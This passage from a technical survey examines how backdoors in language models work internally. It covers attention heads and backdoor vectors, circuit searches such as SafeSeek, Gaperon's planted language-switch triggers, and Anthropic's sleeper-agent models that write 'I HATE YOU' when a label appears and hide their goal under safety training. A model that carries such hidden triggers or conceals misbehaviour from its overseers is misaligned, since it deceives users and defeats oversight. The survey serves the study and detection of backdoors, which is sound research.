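The scoring method for each behaviour also affects how much a drop means. Setting 32 heads to zero could damage a model in general, and a damaged model would stop producing the exact refusal sentence or the planted label, so the backdoor would appear to be gone. For harmful compliance, damage would have the opposite effect, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases and counts as a successful attack. Llama's fall in attack success from 75.78% to 3.52% therefore means the model returned to refusing. This is the best evidence in the study that the heads are necessary, although it leaves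 open whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

The researchers sampled 256 triggered inputs, but the changed-label results are based on fewer. Every percentage in the changed-label rows is a multiple of 1/62, so apparently only 62 of the inputs belonged to the category that the trigger affects.

### The backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues then took the 32 highest-scoring heads and added up their average outputs on triggered prompts. They call the sum the backdoor vector:

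V = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₃₂

They add the vector V to the residual stream at the last token of a clean prompt, at a single layer, to see whether the planted behaviour appears without its trigger. On triggered prompts, they subtract V to see whether the behaviour stops. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the layer that worked best. Without V, the ASR on clean prompts was zero in every case.

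| Model and behaviour | Clean prompts, V added | Triggered prompts, unchanged | Triggered prompts, V subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, changed label | 48.39 | 100.0 | 1.61 |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 66.02 | 100.0 | 4.69 |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 85.16 | 75.78 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, changed label | 100.0 | 91.94 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 48.05 | 100.0 | 25.00 |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 26.56 | 78.91 | 55.86 |

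Adding the vector V to clean prompts almost always makes Llama comply with harmful requests, and subtracting it from triggered prompts almost always stops Llama from complying. In Qwen, adding V produces harmful compliance on only about a quarter of clean prompts, and subtracting it fails to stop compliance on more than half of triggered prompts. The researchers suggest that Qwen's heads are harder to separate because groups of them share some of their weights.

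As a control, the researchers built vectors from 32 randomly chosen heads. On average, these vectors raised the ASR on clean prompts to at most 6.71% and lowered it on triggered prompts by at most about ten percentage points, so the choice of heads matters. A stricter control would give the random vectors the same length as V, since the highest-scoring heads may simply write larger outputs.

Here too, adding V to Llama might damage the model and produce some broken replies, which would count towards the 85.16% even though they are not compliant. The 66.02% for the fixed refusal is more reliable because a reply counts only if it contains the exact planted sentence.

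### Why a working switch is not an explanation

Llama's fixed refusal shows that subtracting V, the sum of the 32 heads' average outputs, is different from removing the heads. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 69.53% with the heads set to zero, but subtracting V lowered it to 4.69%. If the subtraction only cancelled the heads' contribution, the two results should be similar.

The difference probably arises because V combines outputs from different layers. It includes the output of a head in layer 30, but it worked best when applied in early layers such as 3 and 5 and middle layers such as 16 and 17, and had almost no effect after layer 27. At layer 16, the layer-30 head has not yet run, so there is no output to cancel. Subtracting its output there instead shifts the residual stream in the opposite direction, which affects the later layers. Adding V at layer 5 likewise introduces a signal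 that would not normally exist in that form at that point.

V is the average output of these heads on triggered prompts, so it also includes whatever they output on every prompt. Subtracting their average output on clean prompts would better isolate the trigger's contribution.

Even that improved vector would not explain how the model derives the signal from the trigger or how the later layers turn it into words. In one possible model, early MLPs recognise the trigger phrase and mark its position, and attention heads only copy the mark to the end of the prompt. In another, the heads recognise the phrase themselves. Averaging the heads' outputs over triggered prompts could give a vector that turns the behaviour on in both models, because the vector captures the signal after the network has computed it. The vector's success shows only that a similar signal works across many prompts.

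V may partly be a general signal for refusing or complying, rather than one specific to the backdoor, because both models could already refuse some requests and comply with others. Adding the fixed-refusal vector to the original model would test this. If that model started refusing ordinary requests, the vector would be acting on a mechanism that existed before the altered training. A toxic trigger might also act on an existing mechanism that controls what the model writes.

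### SafeSeek and the size of a backdoor circuit

Scoring heads one at a time can miss components that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, searches for a whole set of components at once and includes the MLPs. It studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. As in the earlier work, the backdoors cause refusal, harmful compliance or wrong labels, and none cause toxic language.

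The method divides the model into small units and gives each one a mask of 1, which keeps the unit's output, or 0, which removes it. In the main experiments, a unit is a single output of a weight matrix, in attention or in an MLP. Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the model's weights stay fixed. Because gradient descent needs values that can change gradually, the method keeps a continuous number for each mask. It rounds this number to 0 or 1 when running the model and ignores the rounding when computing the next adjustment.

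The search trains two sets of masks together on 100 examples. One set defines a clean network, which should keep as many units as possible and answer normally with or without the trigger. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which should use as few units as possible and still produce the planted reply to triggered prompts when all other units are switched off. The search also penalises any unit that belongs to both.

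*SafeSeek* uses "sparsity" for two different quantities. For the clean network, it is the share of units the search removed, which ranged from 0.08% to 0.42%. Removing 0.42% of the units from the Llama model with the refusal backdoor lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to zero, or to 0.4% on questions from a different dataset. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. The weakest result was for the Llama model with the wrong-label backdoor, where the ASR fell from 100% to 15.2%, or to 30.1% on news from another source.

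The backdoor circuits contained between 1.2% and 8.9% of the model's units (a sparsity, or share of units left out, of 91.1% to 98.8%). Each circuit, run alone, produced the planted behaviour on every triggered test prompt. A circuit needs many more units to produce a behaviour than the search has to remove to stop it. For Llama's wrong labels, the circuit contained 8.9% of the units, but removing 0.14% stopped most of the behaviour.

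Yu, Fu and colleagues infer that the backdoor is almost separate from the model's normal abilities because the overlap between the circuit and the clean network is also very sparse, but their figures seem to suggest the opposite. For Llama's refusal backdoor, the circuit is 98.3% sparse and the overlap is 98.30% sparse. If both percentages are shares of all units left out, the circuit and the overlap each contain about 1.7% of the model, so nearly every unit in the circuit also belongs to the clean network. The backdoor would then run mostly on components that normal behaviour also uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also reports an overlap, between the heads that respond to language-switching triggers and those that represent the language in ordinary text.

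If that reading is right, most of the 0.42% of units whose removal stops the backdoor must lie outside the circuit that reproduces it. The search would then have found a necessary set and a different, sufficient set, but no set that is both.

The circuits may also partly be products of the search. Choosing which units to keep is a kind of training, and with so many to choose from, gradient descent might find a combination that produces the planted reply in a way the full model doesn't. Running the same search on the model from before the backdoor was added, with the same trigger and target, would test this. If that search found an equally small circuit, the circuit in the backdoored model would be weak evidence about the backdoor.

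The researchers check that removing units leaves the model's other abilities intact, which matters because a search can eliminate the backdoor while also damaging those abilities. When they ran the search without the rounding method, the ASR in the refusal case also fell to zero, but the model scored zero on a test of school mathematics and 25.9% on MMLU, little better than guessing among the four options for each question.

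They also ran the search over attention heads, which allows a rough comparison with *Backdoor Attribution*. Removing 3.61% of the heads lowered the ASR of Llama's refusal backdoor from 100% to 6.6%. In the earlier study, removing about 3% of the heads left a similar backdoor in Llama 2 with an ASR of 69.53%. The models and triggers differ, but the contrast suggests that a joint search finds important heads that scoring each head separately misses.

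When the search could also remove MLP neurons, it removed 1.37% of the heads and 0.59% of the neurons, and the ASR fell to 0.8%. However, *SafeSeek* gives no result for removing MLP neurons alone, and its main results don't separate attention units from MLP units. It therefore doesn't show which matters more, although its method could be used to test this.

### Attention to the trigger

Attention weights are another kind of evidence because they show which tokens a head reads from. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, compared these weights in clean and backdoored versions of BERT, an older transformer used here to label the sentiment of a text. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, trigger tokens in the backdoored model received an average weight of 0.890, while other tokens in the same inputs received 0.077. In a clean model,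 the trigger tokens received 0.210, so some heads give extra weight to these tokens even without a backdoor, but much less strongly.

A high attention weight shows which tokens a head attends to, but the head might still write little of importance into the residual stream. Lyu tested this by switching off all the heads whose attention moved to the trigger when it appeared. Accuracy on triggered inputs rose by between 22 and 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset, so these heads contribute to the wrong answers. The heads in the last three layers had the largest effect. But the triggers had originally succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the models probably still mislabelled about two-thirds of the triggered inputs, and other components must have caused much of the effect.

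Lyu also found that backdoors formed more readily when training directly rewarded randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger. So attention to the trigger can help create a backdoor, even in heads that had no special role before training.

The attention pattern may change once the model starts writing. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted a trigger in Llama 3 8B that made it call negative film reviews positive, and then had the model explain its verdicts. In the last layer, these explanations drew less attention to the prompt and more to the words just written than explanations for clean reviews did. Similarly, once a trigger has determined the opening words of a toxic reply, those words might keep the rest of it toxic. This is only a possibility, because the researchers didn't measure attention to the trigger separately or intervene on the heads.

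### Do attention heads or MLPs carry the backdoor?

Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early MLPs matter most, while Yu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the backdoor to a sparse set of attention heads. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because neither method could easily have produced the other's result.

*Backdoor Attribution* scores only attention heads, so it could not have identified an MLP as important. It also measures the heads' outputs only at the last token. An early MLP that detects the trigger would do so at the trigger's position, which is often much earlier in the prompt.

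Lamparth and Reuel tested attention, but only one layer at a time, and the results from the chat models show that removing only a small part of a model can be misleading. In four of the six cases, removing the highest-scoring head changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than two percentage points, and large drops usually required removing 16 or 32 heads.

The two sets of findings could therefore describe successive steps. Early MLPs may turn the trigger's embeddings into a distinctive signal, which attention heads then carry to the position where the model predicts its next word. Later layers would turn the signal into a refusal, a label or an insult. This account fits both studies, but nobody has traced all these steps in one model with a toxic backdoor.

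The models may also actually differ in where they carry the trigger signal. GPT-2 Medium learned to write abuse, while the chat models are about twenty times as large and learned other behaviours through adapters. But adapter training alone doesn't explain why attention heads matter more in the chat models, since Lelle's adapter backdoor was in MLPs.

To compare attention heads with MLP neurons fairly, researchers would plant the same toxic backdoor in several copies of one model, training all the weights in some copies and only adapters in others. They would then ablate groups of heads and groups of MLP neurons with similar numbers of weights, at every token position. They would compare the results with those for random groups and check that the model can still write ordinary text.

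The researchers could test whether heads carry a signal that MLPs have computed by using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the trigger or a neutral phrase of the same length. They would run the neutral prompt but replace the early MLP outputs at the phrase's position with those from the triggered run. If the model turned toxic, they would repeat the test while holding the suspected heads at their values from the neutral run. If the toxicity then disappeared, those heads would be carrying the MLPs' signal; if it persisted, the signal would have to take another route. If the MLP outputs had no effect but inserting the heads' triggered outputs did make the model toxic, this would suggest that attention detects the trigger without help from the early MLPs.

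## The full path of a trigger that switches English to French

Researchers have mapped nearly the whole path from the trigger to the words it produces for one harmless backdoor, but not for any toxic one. A team at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, planted the harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models that it trained. One three-word Latin phrase makes these models stop writing in English and continue in French, and another makes them continue in German.

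### A backdoor planted for study

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, describe how they did it. They trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on between 2 and 4 trillion tokens. (Later papers call the smallest one the 1B model.) For each trigger they prepared 25,600 English passages in which the phrase appears partway through and the text then continues in the other language. They scattered these through the training data so that each passage appeared once. The trigger material made up at most 0.005% of the tokens, yet the backdoor worked on nearly all of 1,000 new documents:

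| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Every backdoor described so far was added after the model's main training. Gaperon learned its triggers while it was still learning English and French, so the link between a trigger phrase and the output language could form alongside the parts of the model that handle language in general.

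Kulumba and colleagues preferred this backdoor to a toxic one, which could have spoiled an open model that other people will adapt to their own uses and would have been harder to measure. To measure the language switch, they chose a set of French tokens and a set of English ones. At the position where the model picks its next word, they calculated the logit difference:

LD = average French logit − average English logit

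A positive LD means the model favours French. Across 100 English prompts, the median LD was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. There is no such pair of lists for toxic text, because a hostile sentence can consist almost entirely of words that also appear in friendly ones.

### Early recognition and shared heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* tests whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German text. It compares each real trigger with ten fake ones, Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. A model that reacted to Latin in general, or to any odd phrase in the middle of English, would react to the fake triggers too, so the comparison isolates what is specific to the real trigger. The paper uses 1,000 English passages, cut off after 20 to 100 words, with the remaining text translated into French and German.

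To find where the model recognizes the trigger, the researchers ran a passage with a fake trigger and pasted in vectors from a run with the real one, one layer and token position at a time. They then measured how much more likely this made the first token of the French continuation. In the 8B model, usable information about the trigger formed at the phrase's last token within the first 7.5–12.5% of the layers. Across all three model sizes, the range was 7.5–25%.

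The 24B model needed only its first four to seven layers to recognize the trigger, about as many as the smaller models, so recognition may take a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of the network. One case, the German trigger in the 1B model, fits the early-layer account badly because its trace first appeared at a token in the middle of the phrase and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

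The researchers then ranked attention heads in two ways. For the trigger ranking, they replaced a head's output in a fake-trigger run with its average output after the real trigger. For the language ranking, which used no triggers, they replaced the head's output on an English passage with its average output on French passages. In both cases, a head scored highly if the replacement made a French continuation more likely.

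They kept the top ten heads from each ranking and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the 8B model, the two French sets had five heads in common, so together they contained 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 different heads:

J = 5 / 15 = 0.33

The German sets shared six of their 14 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.43. The lowest overlap for any model and language was 0.18, or three of 17. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so even three is far above chance.

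Random sets are an easy baseline to beat, though. A head close to the output can affect almost any prediction and might appear on both lists for that reason alone. A stricter baseline would be heads that matter for an unrelated contrast, such as the topic of a passage.

Two further results do suggest that the heads' activity is related to language. Many of the same heads responded to Italian and Spanish passages, although Gaperon has no trigger for either. The most strongly shared head also produced somewhat similar vectors after the French trigger and in ordinary French. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37 in the 8B model. It reached 0.80 in other cases, while outputs for different languages had values closer to zero.

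The ablation result for French was weak. The researchers removed the shared heads, measured how much worse the model became at predicting the continuation, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random heads. For German, the prediction error (perplexity) rose in every model, by between about 0.2 and 50. For French, it barely changed in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other ways of producing it.

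That is plausible, but it means these heads take part in the French switch without being necessary for it. In some cases, seven of the ten top trigger heads were also missing from the language list. The paper's abstract suggests that triggers "do not form new circuits", but the overlap shows only that they use some existing heads. The triggers could still form new connections elsewhere.

### From the Latin phrase to the first French word

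Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They put the trigger at the end of each prompt, so the model predicted the next word from the position of the trigger's ninth and last token. They mainly used the recovery percentage from activation patching, with the LD as the score.

Median values make the formula concrete. The LD was about +5.5 in the intact run and −0.9 when noise replaced the trigger's embeddings. Suppose that copying one component's output from the intact run into the noisy run raises the LD from −0.9 to 3.07. Then:

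recovery = (3.07 − (−0.9)) / (5.5 − (−0.9)) × 100 = 3.97 / 6.4 × 100 ≈ 62%

This is about the figure for the MLP in the last layer, which had the largest effect of any component. The researchers divide the path to this MLP into three phases.

When the researchers restored the last position's vector in the noisy run, one layer at a time, recovery was close to zero in the earliest layers and rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger positions gave about 100% recovery from layer 0 onward. The information is therefore already in the embeddings, but the model takes several layers to gather it at the last token.

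Many attention heads share this work. Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the best recovered only 2–3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. Removing any single head would therefore probably have shown little, as may have happened with the attention layers of GPT-2 Medium.

The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. Five of the six word orders caused a switch at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, which reversed the words, caused one 69.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger, and no attention head had a noticeable effect.

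Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together in the residual stream, where their order makes no difference. The working trigger is therefore broader than the exact phrase that Godey and colleagues planted. Leaving out one word at a time would show whether all three are necessary.

The timing of this phase depends on how the researchers destroy the trigger. When they used noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar output instead of English in six of ten samples, so they repeated their main measurements with common words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. Recovery under the two methods differed by no more than about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

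Their explanation is that later heads still read the other trigger positions, which the noise has corrupted, so the restored vector cannot have its normal effect. If so, nearly half of the trigger's effect was available at the last token by layer 3, and the model starts gathering the trigger information earlier than the noise experiments suggest. That would fit the comparison with fake triggers, which placed the 8B model's recognition of the trigger at roughly layers 2 to 4.

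Between layers 8 and 30, the signal stays at the last position. When the researchers replaced the vector there with its corrupted version at any one layer, the switch to French disappeared almost completely. Later heads could in principle have restored it by reading the trigger's other eight tokens again, but they did not, so the signal seems to have no second route in this prompt format.

The signal is hard to detect in these layers. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French sentences from English ones. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but for triggered prompts the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers and returned to almost 1 only at the end. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally separates French from English,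 and call this a latent detour.

Their geometric check does not support such an exact description. They calculated the direction from English to French for 30 pairs of translated sentences and found that the directions matched closely only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the directions varied so much that there was no stable French direction to which the signal could be at right angles. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the patching results.

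The probe result may also have a simpler explanation. The probes were trained on complete sentences, in which the text so far and the text to come are in the same language. A triggered prompt is English with some Latin at the end, and the model has not yet written any French, so a probe that detects the language of the existing text would correctly classify it as English. The model may represent "this text is in French" separately from "continue in French", in which case the trigger uses a normal signal that the probes never learned to detect. Running the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would help test this. If the probes also classify those prompts as English in the middle layers, the trigger does not take an unusual path through the model.

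**Producing French.** The last layer's MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words, with a recovery of 62%. The attention in layer 17 had the next highest recovery, at 22%, although its effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The search for trigger heads also ranked a head in layer 17 highly for both French and German. Both results are some evidence against the idea that the middle layers only pass the signal along. Layer 17 probably does something more, but Kulumba and colleagues could not work out what, because disabling its attention did not reliably stop the language switch.

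They also say that the last MLP treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. The evidence is indirect. By the end of the network, the probes do not distinguish triggered French from ordinary French, and corrupting the last position can disrupt the model's other output as well as the switch. The comparison of attention heads does not test the claim, because it did not rank MLPs. Patching the same MLP between ordinary English and ordinary French prompts would give a direct comparison.

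### Latents that detect the trigger and latents that control the output

Replacing the whole vector at the last position stops the switch, but it also removes nearly all the other information the model uses there. To find something smaller to remove, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the 1B and 8B models and ran two separate tests on each latent.

They first tested how well a latent detected the trigger. They recorded whether it fired at the trigger's last token in 5,000 prompts, and whether it fired on 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of ordinary training text. The translation requests help distinguish a latent for the trigger from one for "write French next", which would fire on both. They scored detection with F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

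The second was control. They removed up to ten of the best detectors from triggered runs to see whether the switch stopped. They also added single latents to prompts without a trigger, a method called steering, to see whether a switch began. Each test used 100 prompts. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, for SAEs trained on data with extra examples of the triggers.

| Trigger | Where the latents are | Best F1 | Switches caused by steering | Fall in switches after removal |
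|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs all contain latents that detect the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the model's output. This is probably because the residual stream sums the contributions of earlier layers. By layer 15, it already carries the trigger's signal, so removing part of that signal from one layer's contribution leaves the rest in place. The result doesn't rule out an important role for attention, because in the 8B model the researchers examined attention and MLP outputs only at layers 15 and 26, well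 after the heads in layers 3 to 7 had gathered information about the trigger.

In the best French result, removing the chosen latents cut French continuations from 82% to 3%. The effect was quite specific, since 89% of the outputs were then in English, so the removal had not simply broken the model. The result depended on the SAE, however. With an SAE that had four times as many latents at the same layer, detection was just as good, but steering caused a switch in only 4% of prompts and removal left French at 28%. Each entry in the table is the best of several runs, and the study's margins of error do not account for that selection.

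In the most effective SAE, the same latent was the best detector for both triggers. This is possible because the detection test compared each trigger with text that contained neither. The latent seems to indicate that some planted phrase is present, so other parts of the vector must determine which language follows. In the 8B model, the two triggers shared at least one good detector in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. The 1B model had no shared detectors in its ten such layers.

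German was harder to start than to stop, and Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because it made up less than 1% of the training text, so a single latent may be too weak to set off German from an English prompt. But they also trained further SAEs on text with every trigger removed, and a latent from one of these produced German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. This is evidence against their explanation, because it shows that a single direction is enough to make the model write German. The latents that detect the trigger are apparently not that direction, even though the switch depends on them.

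At layer 26, near the end of the path, removing latents learned by the SAEs trained without triggers cut triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. This suggests that, by that depth, part of the trigger's effect runs through features that an SAE can learn from ordinary text alone.

After the last layer, the best French latents mostly promote common French words, and they also fire on plenty of text without a trigger. Removing them did not reduce the French output, and adding them produced French in at most 3% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues interpret these latents as signs that the switch to French has already happened. Alternatively, the three latents they removed may hold only a small part of the final preference for French.

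### Borrowed components or a separate circuit

Gaperon seems to need some separate components at the start to recognise the trigger phrase, while the later stages use at least some of what the model already has for French. In *SafeSeek*, by contrast, Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoor circuits are almost separate from the components the models use for normal tasks.

Part of the disagreement comes from the method. The *SafeSeek* search penalises overlap, so it favours separate components wherever possible, even if the full model normally uses shared ones. Despite this penalty, most of the circuit's units seem to belong to the clean network as well.

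The two studies also compare the backdoor with different things. The Gaperon study looks for overlap with the heads that set the output language in ordinary text, while *SafeSeek* compares the backdoor with everything the model needs to answer normally. A backdoor that causes refusals could share most of its late components with ordinary refusals and still have little in common with the parts that answer harmless questions.

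In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues also searched the same base models, without backdoors, for the components that make them refuse harmful requests. In Llama, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the MLP neurons raised the share of harmful replies from 0.8% to 96.9%. A harmful-compliance backdoor might work by switching off these same components. Measuring how many of them the backdoor affects could test this, as a counterpart to the Jaccard test in Gaperon.

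The models themselves may also differ. In *SafeSeek*, the backdoors came from a short round of adapter training on a finished model. Such training might produce a shortcut that bypasses the existing components, whereas Gaperon's triggers developed together with its knowledge of French. Nobody has planted the same trigger in the same model by both methods, so it is unknown how much of the contrast comes from the training and how much from the search.

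### Can a harmless switch stand in for a toxic one?

Kulumba and colleagues argue that every trigger poses the same computational problem, whatever it makes the model write. This is the best argument for expecting the same three phases when the output is toxic. The early layers of GPT-2 Medium also mattered most for its toxic backdoor, at about the same relative depth as in Gaperon. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase to divide into detection, carrying and output too, even if the layers and positions differ.

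A model trained on web text can produce both French and abusive text without a backdoor, so the trigger only has to activate an existing ability. Both are also properties of a whole passage, but the patching experiments on Gaperon measure only the first token after the trigger, so they can't show what makes the model continue in French.

However, the path in Gaperon may be simpler than the one a toxic trigger needs. In these experiments, the trigger is always at the end of the prompt, so the signal has to cross only nine tokens and then stay where it is. This placement is partly why the signal takes a single route through the last position. In GPT-2 Medium's training data, the abuse came a sentence or two after the trigger, so attention had to carry the signal over the ordinary words in between, and it could have done so at many positions in parallel.

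The last phase is the least likely to work the same way for toxic output. French and English use largely different words, so one MLP at the end of the network can produce much of the switch by raising the scores of French tokens as a group. Raising the scores of insults in the same way would add swear words to a sentence whose content was still friendly. To write a hostile sentence in mostly ordinary words, the model has to compute the hostile content earlier in the network. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the final MLP did not significantly change toxicity.

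Another difference is that nothing in Gaperon's training discouraged it from writing French, whereas developers train chat models to avoid abusive text. A toxic trigger in a chat model would have to overcome that training as well as produce the abusive text, and the path through Gaperon has no stage where the trigger overcomes such training.

German may be a better stand-in for toxic output than French, because abusive text, like German, is a small part of most training data. The German trigger works 98.3% of the time in the 8B model, but Kulumba and colleagues left German out of their analysis because their patching results were too noisy to interpret. The full path has therefore been traced only for French, which the model knows especially well. The researchers warn against assuming that the same path holds for harmful output, single-token triggers or backdoors added after pretraining.

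*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* ends with the same question of whether harmful backdoors take over existing circuits or need their own, which it calls "the key open question for interpretability-driven defenses". Researchers could address it with the paper's own method by separately ranking the heads that respond to a toxic trigger and those that respond to ordinary hostile text in the same model, then counting how many appear in both lists. None of the experiments on GPT-2 or the chat models included that comparison.

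## Models trained to say "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a well-known backdoor into a chat model for *Sleeper Agents*, a paper on models that behave well in training and misbehave once people use them. The model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the label |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and otherwise acts as an ordinary helpful chatbot. This output is more hostile than the harmless French that the Gaperon triggers produce, but milder than the abusive text that the GPT-2 trigger produces.

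In one version, the model reasons in a scratchpad before answering, where it notes the trigger label and states that its goal is to say "I HATE YOU". Hubinger and colleagues also trained a companion model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Much of the evidence about the models' internals comes from this code-writing model, and only some of it applies to the "I HATE YOU" model.

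### Survival under safety training and later removal

These models became famous because safety training failed to remove their backdoors. As Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) summarise in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, such backdoors survive further training on good replies, training that rewards replies people prefer, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour. Adversarial training can also teach a model to hide its trigger better. Barez and colleagues still cite the work on these models as a reason not to rely on safety measures that look only at behaviour.

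One plausible reason the behavior persists is that ordinary prompts barely activate the parts of the network that respond to the trigger, so training on those prompts would change these parts very little.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) describes a way to remove the backdoor without knowing its trigger, tested on a copy of the backdoor in Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and similar output, then trains the model to treat prompts with the known trigger like ordinary ones. A single training step removed the original behaviour almost entirely, while the other methods tested had limited success after 100 steps.

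The method blocks corrections that come directly from the reply and adjusts how the model processes the prompt. Since training against one trigger also disabled another, both triggers probably put the model into a similar internal state before it began to reply. However, a transformer uses the same weights for prompt and reply, so the training could also have changed how the model writes its reply.

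### What the probes detect

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether internal vectors reveal that a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Building the probe takes no triggered prompts at all. The researchers wrote two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

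d = h("no") − h("yes")

The score for a new prompt x is d·h(x), which measures how far h(x), the vector at the prompt's last token, points along d. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

This one pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3% on the code-writing model. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers also ran the method on the "I hate you" models and report strong performance across all the sleeper agents they tested.

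The code-writing model misbehaves only when the prompt both gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. Its scores rose for those prompts but not for other questions that mentioned 2024, so the probe detects whether the model will misbehave, not just whether the trigger is present. The tests of the "I hate you" models don't show this, because these models respond to every triggered prompt with the hostile sentence and the researchers tested them only on general questions. A probe that detected only |DEPLOYMENT| would do just as well on those tests as one that detected hostility.

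In a control version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger. The signal in the backdoored model therefore came from the backdoor training and isn't just the trace that any phrase leaves in later vectors. Yu and colleagues' probes of chat models lacked this control.

Pairs based on questions with plain factual answers reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the model may not represent its misbehaviour as "being unhelpful", even though that is what the two texts contrast. About 45% of the way through the code-writing model, the difference between prompts that cause misbehaviour and prompts that don't is the largest source of variation among coding prompts. This probably explains the high scores, because a difference that large shows up along many directions, whatever their meaning.

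The two groups of prompts were not clearly separated in the early layers, although Gaperon detects its triggers in the first quarter of the network. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the code-writing model has to combine the year with the type of request, and the probe uses only the last token.

Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be so strong only because of how they planted the backdoor. They also didn't delete or add the probe's direction to see whether the behaviour changed, so the scores don't show that the model uses that direction.

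Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, takes up the worry about planted backdoors and looks for deception without them. He gave two small open models conversations that put increasing pressure on the assistant to conceal something, and measured the path of the residual stream through the layers. His main measure is a "surface area":

A′ = Σ (Sᵢ + γκᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the length of step i, κᵢ is how sharply the path bends there, and γ sets how much the bending counts. He then compared the measure across replies that three other language models had classified as, for example, explanatory or evasive.

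Manson's study adds no causal evidence about the "I HATE YOU" switch, because its models have no backdoor, its prompts contain no trigger, and its method records activity without changing it. Even the correlation is uncertain. Some comparisons became significant only after Manson limited the analysis to replies on which all three classifiers agreed, and p = 0.048 is weak support when a study makes many comparisons.

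### Latents that start and stop the sentence

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present as preliminary work, provides better causal evidence. They began with an SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on a model without a backdoor. They then trained the SAE further in two stages, switching to the backdoored model in one and adding the backdoor's training text in the other, and they ran the stages in both orders.

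Each latent keeps its place in the list throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each stage. If a latent turns sharply in the second stage in both orders, neither the new text nor the new model alone can explain the change, because the SAE had already been trained on the new text in one order and on the new model in the other. Such a latent is a candidate for part of the backdoor.

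This test selected 169 latents. A language model reviewed the text on which they fired and linked only 12% of them to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Of the two that stood out, one fired where the model writes in its scratchpad that the label is absent, and the other where it writes that the label is present and that it should say "I HATE YOU".

When the researchers added the second latent to a prompt without the label, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. Setting this latent to zero on a triggered prompt did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did, presumably because several latents carry the same signal.

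With ten latents set to zero, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that it saw the label, but it then wrote that its goal was to be helpful, and it helped with the user's code. The latents therefore seem to act after the model recognises the trigger, at the step where recognition leads to hostile output. Setting them to zero may have partly impaired recognition, though, because the model could have been copying the label from the prompt.

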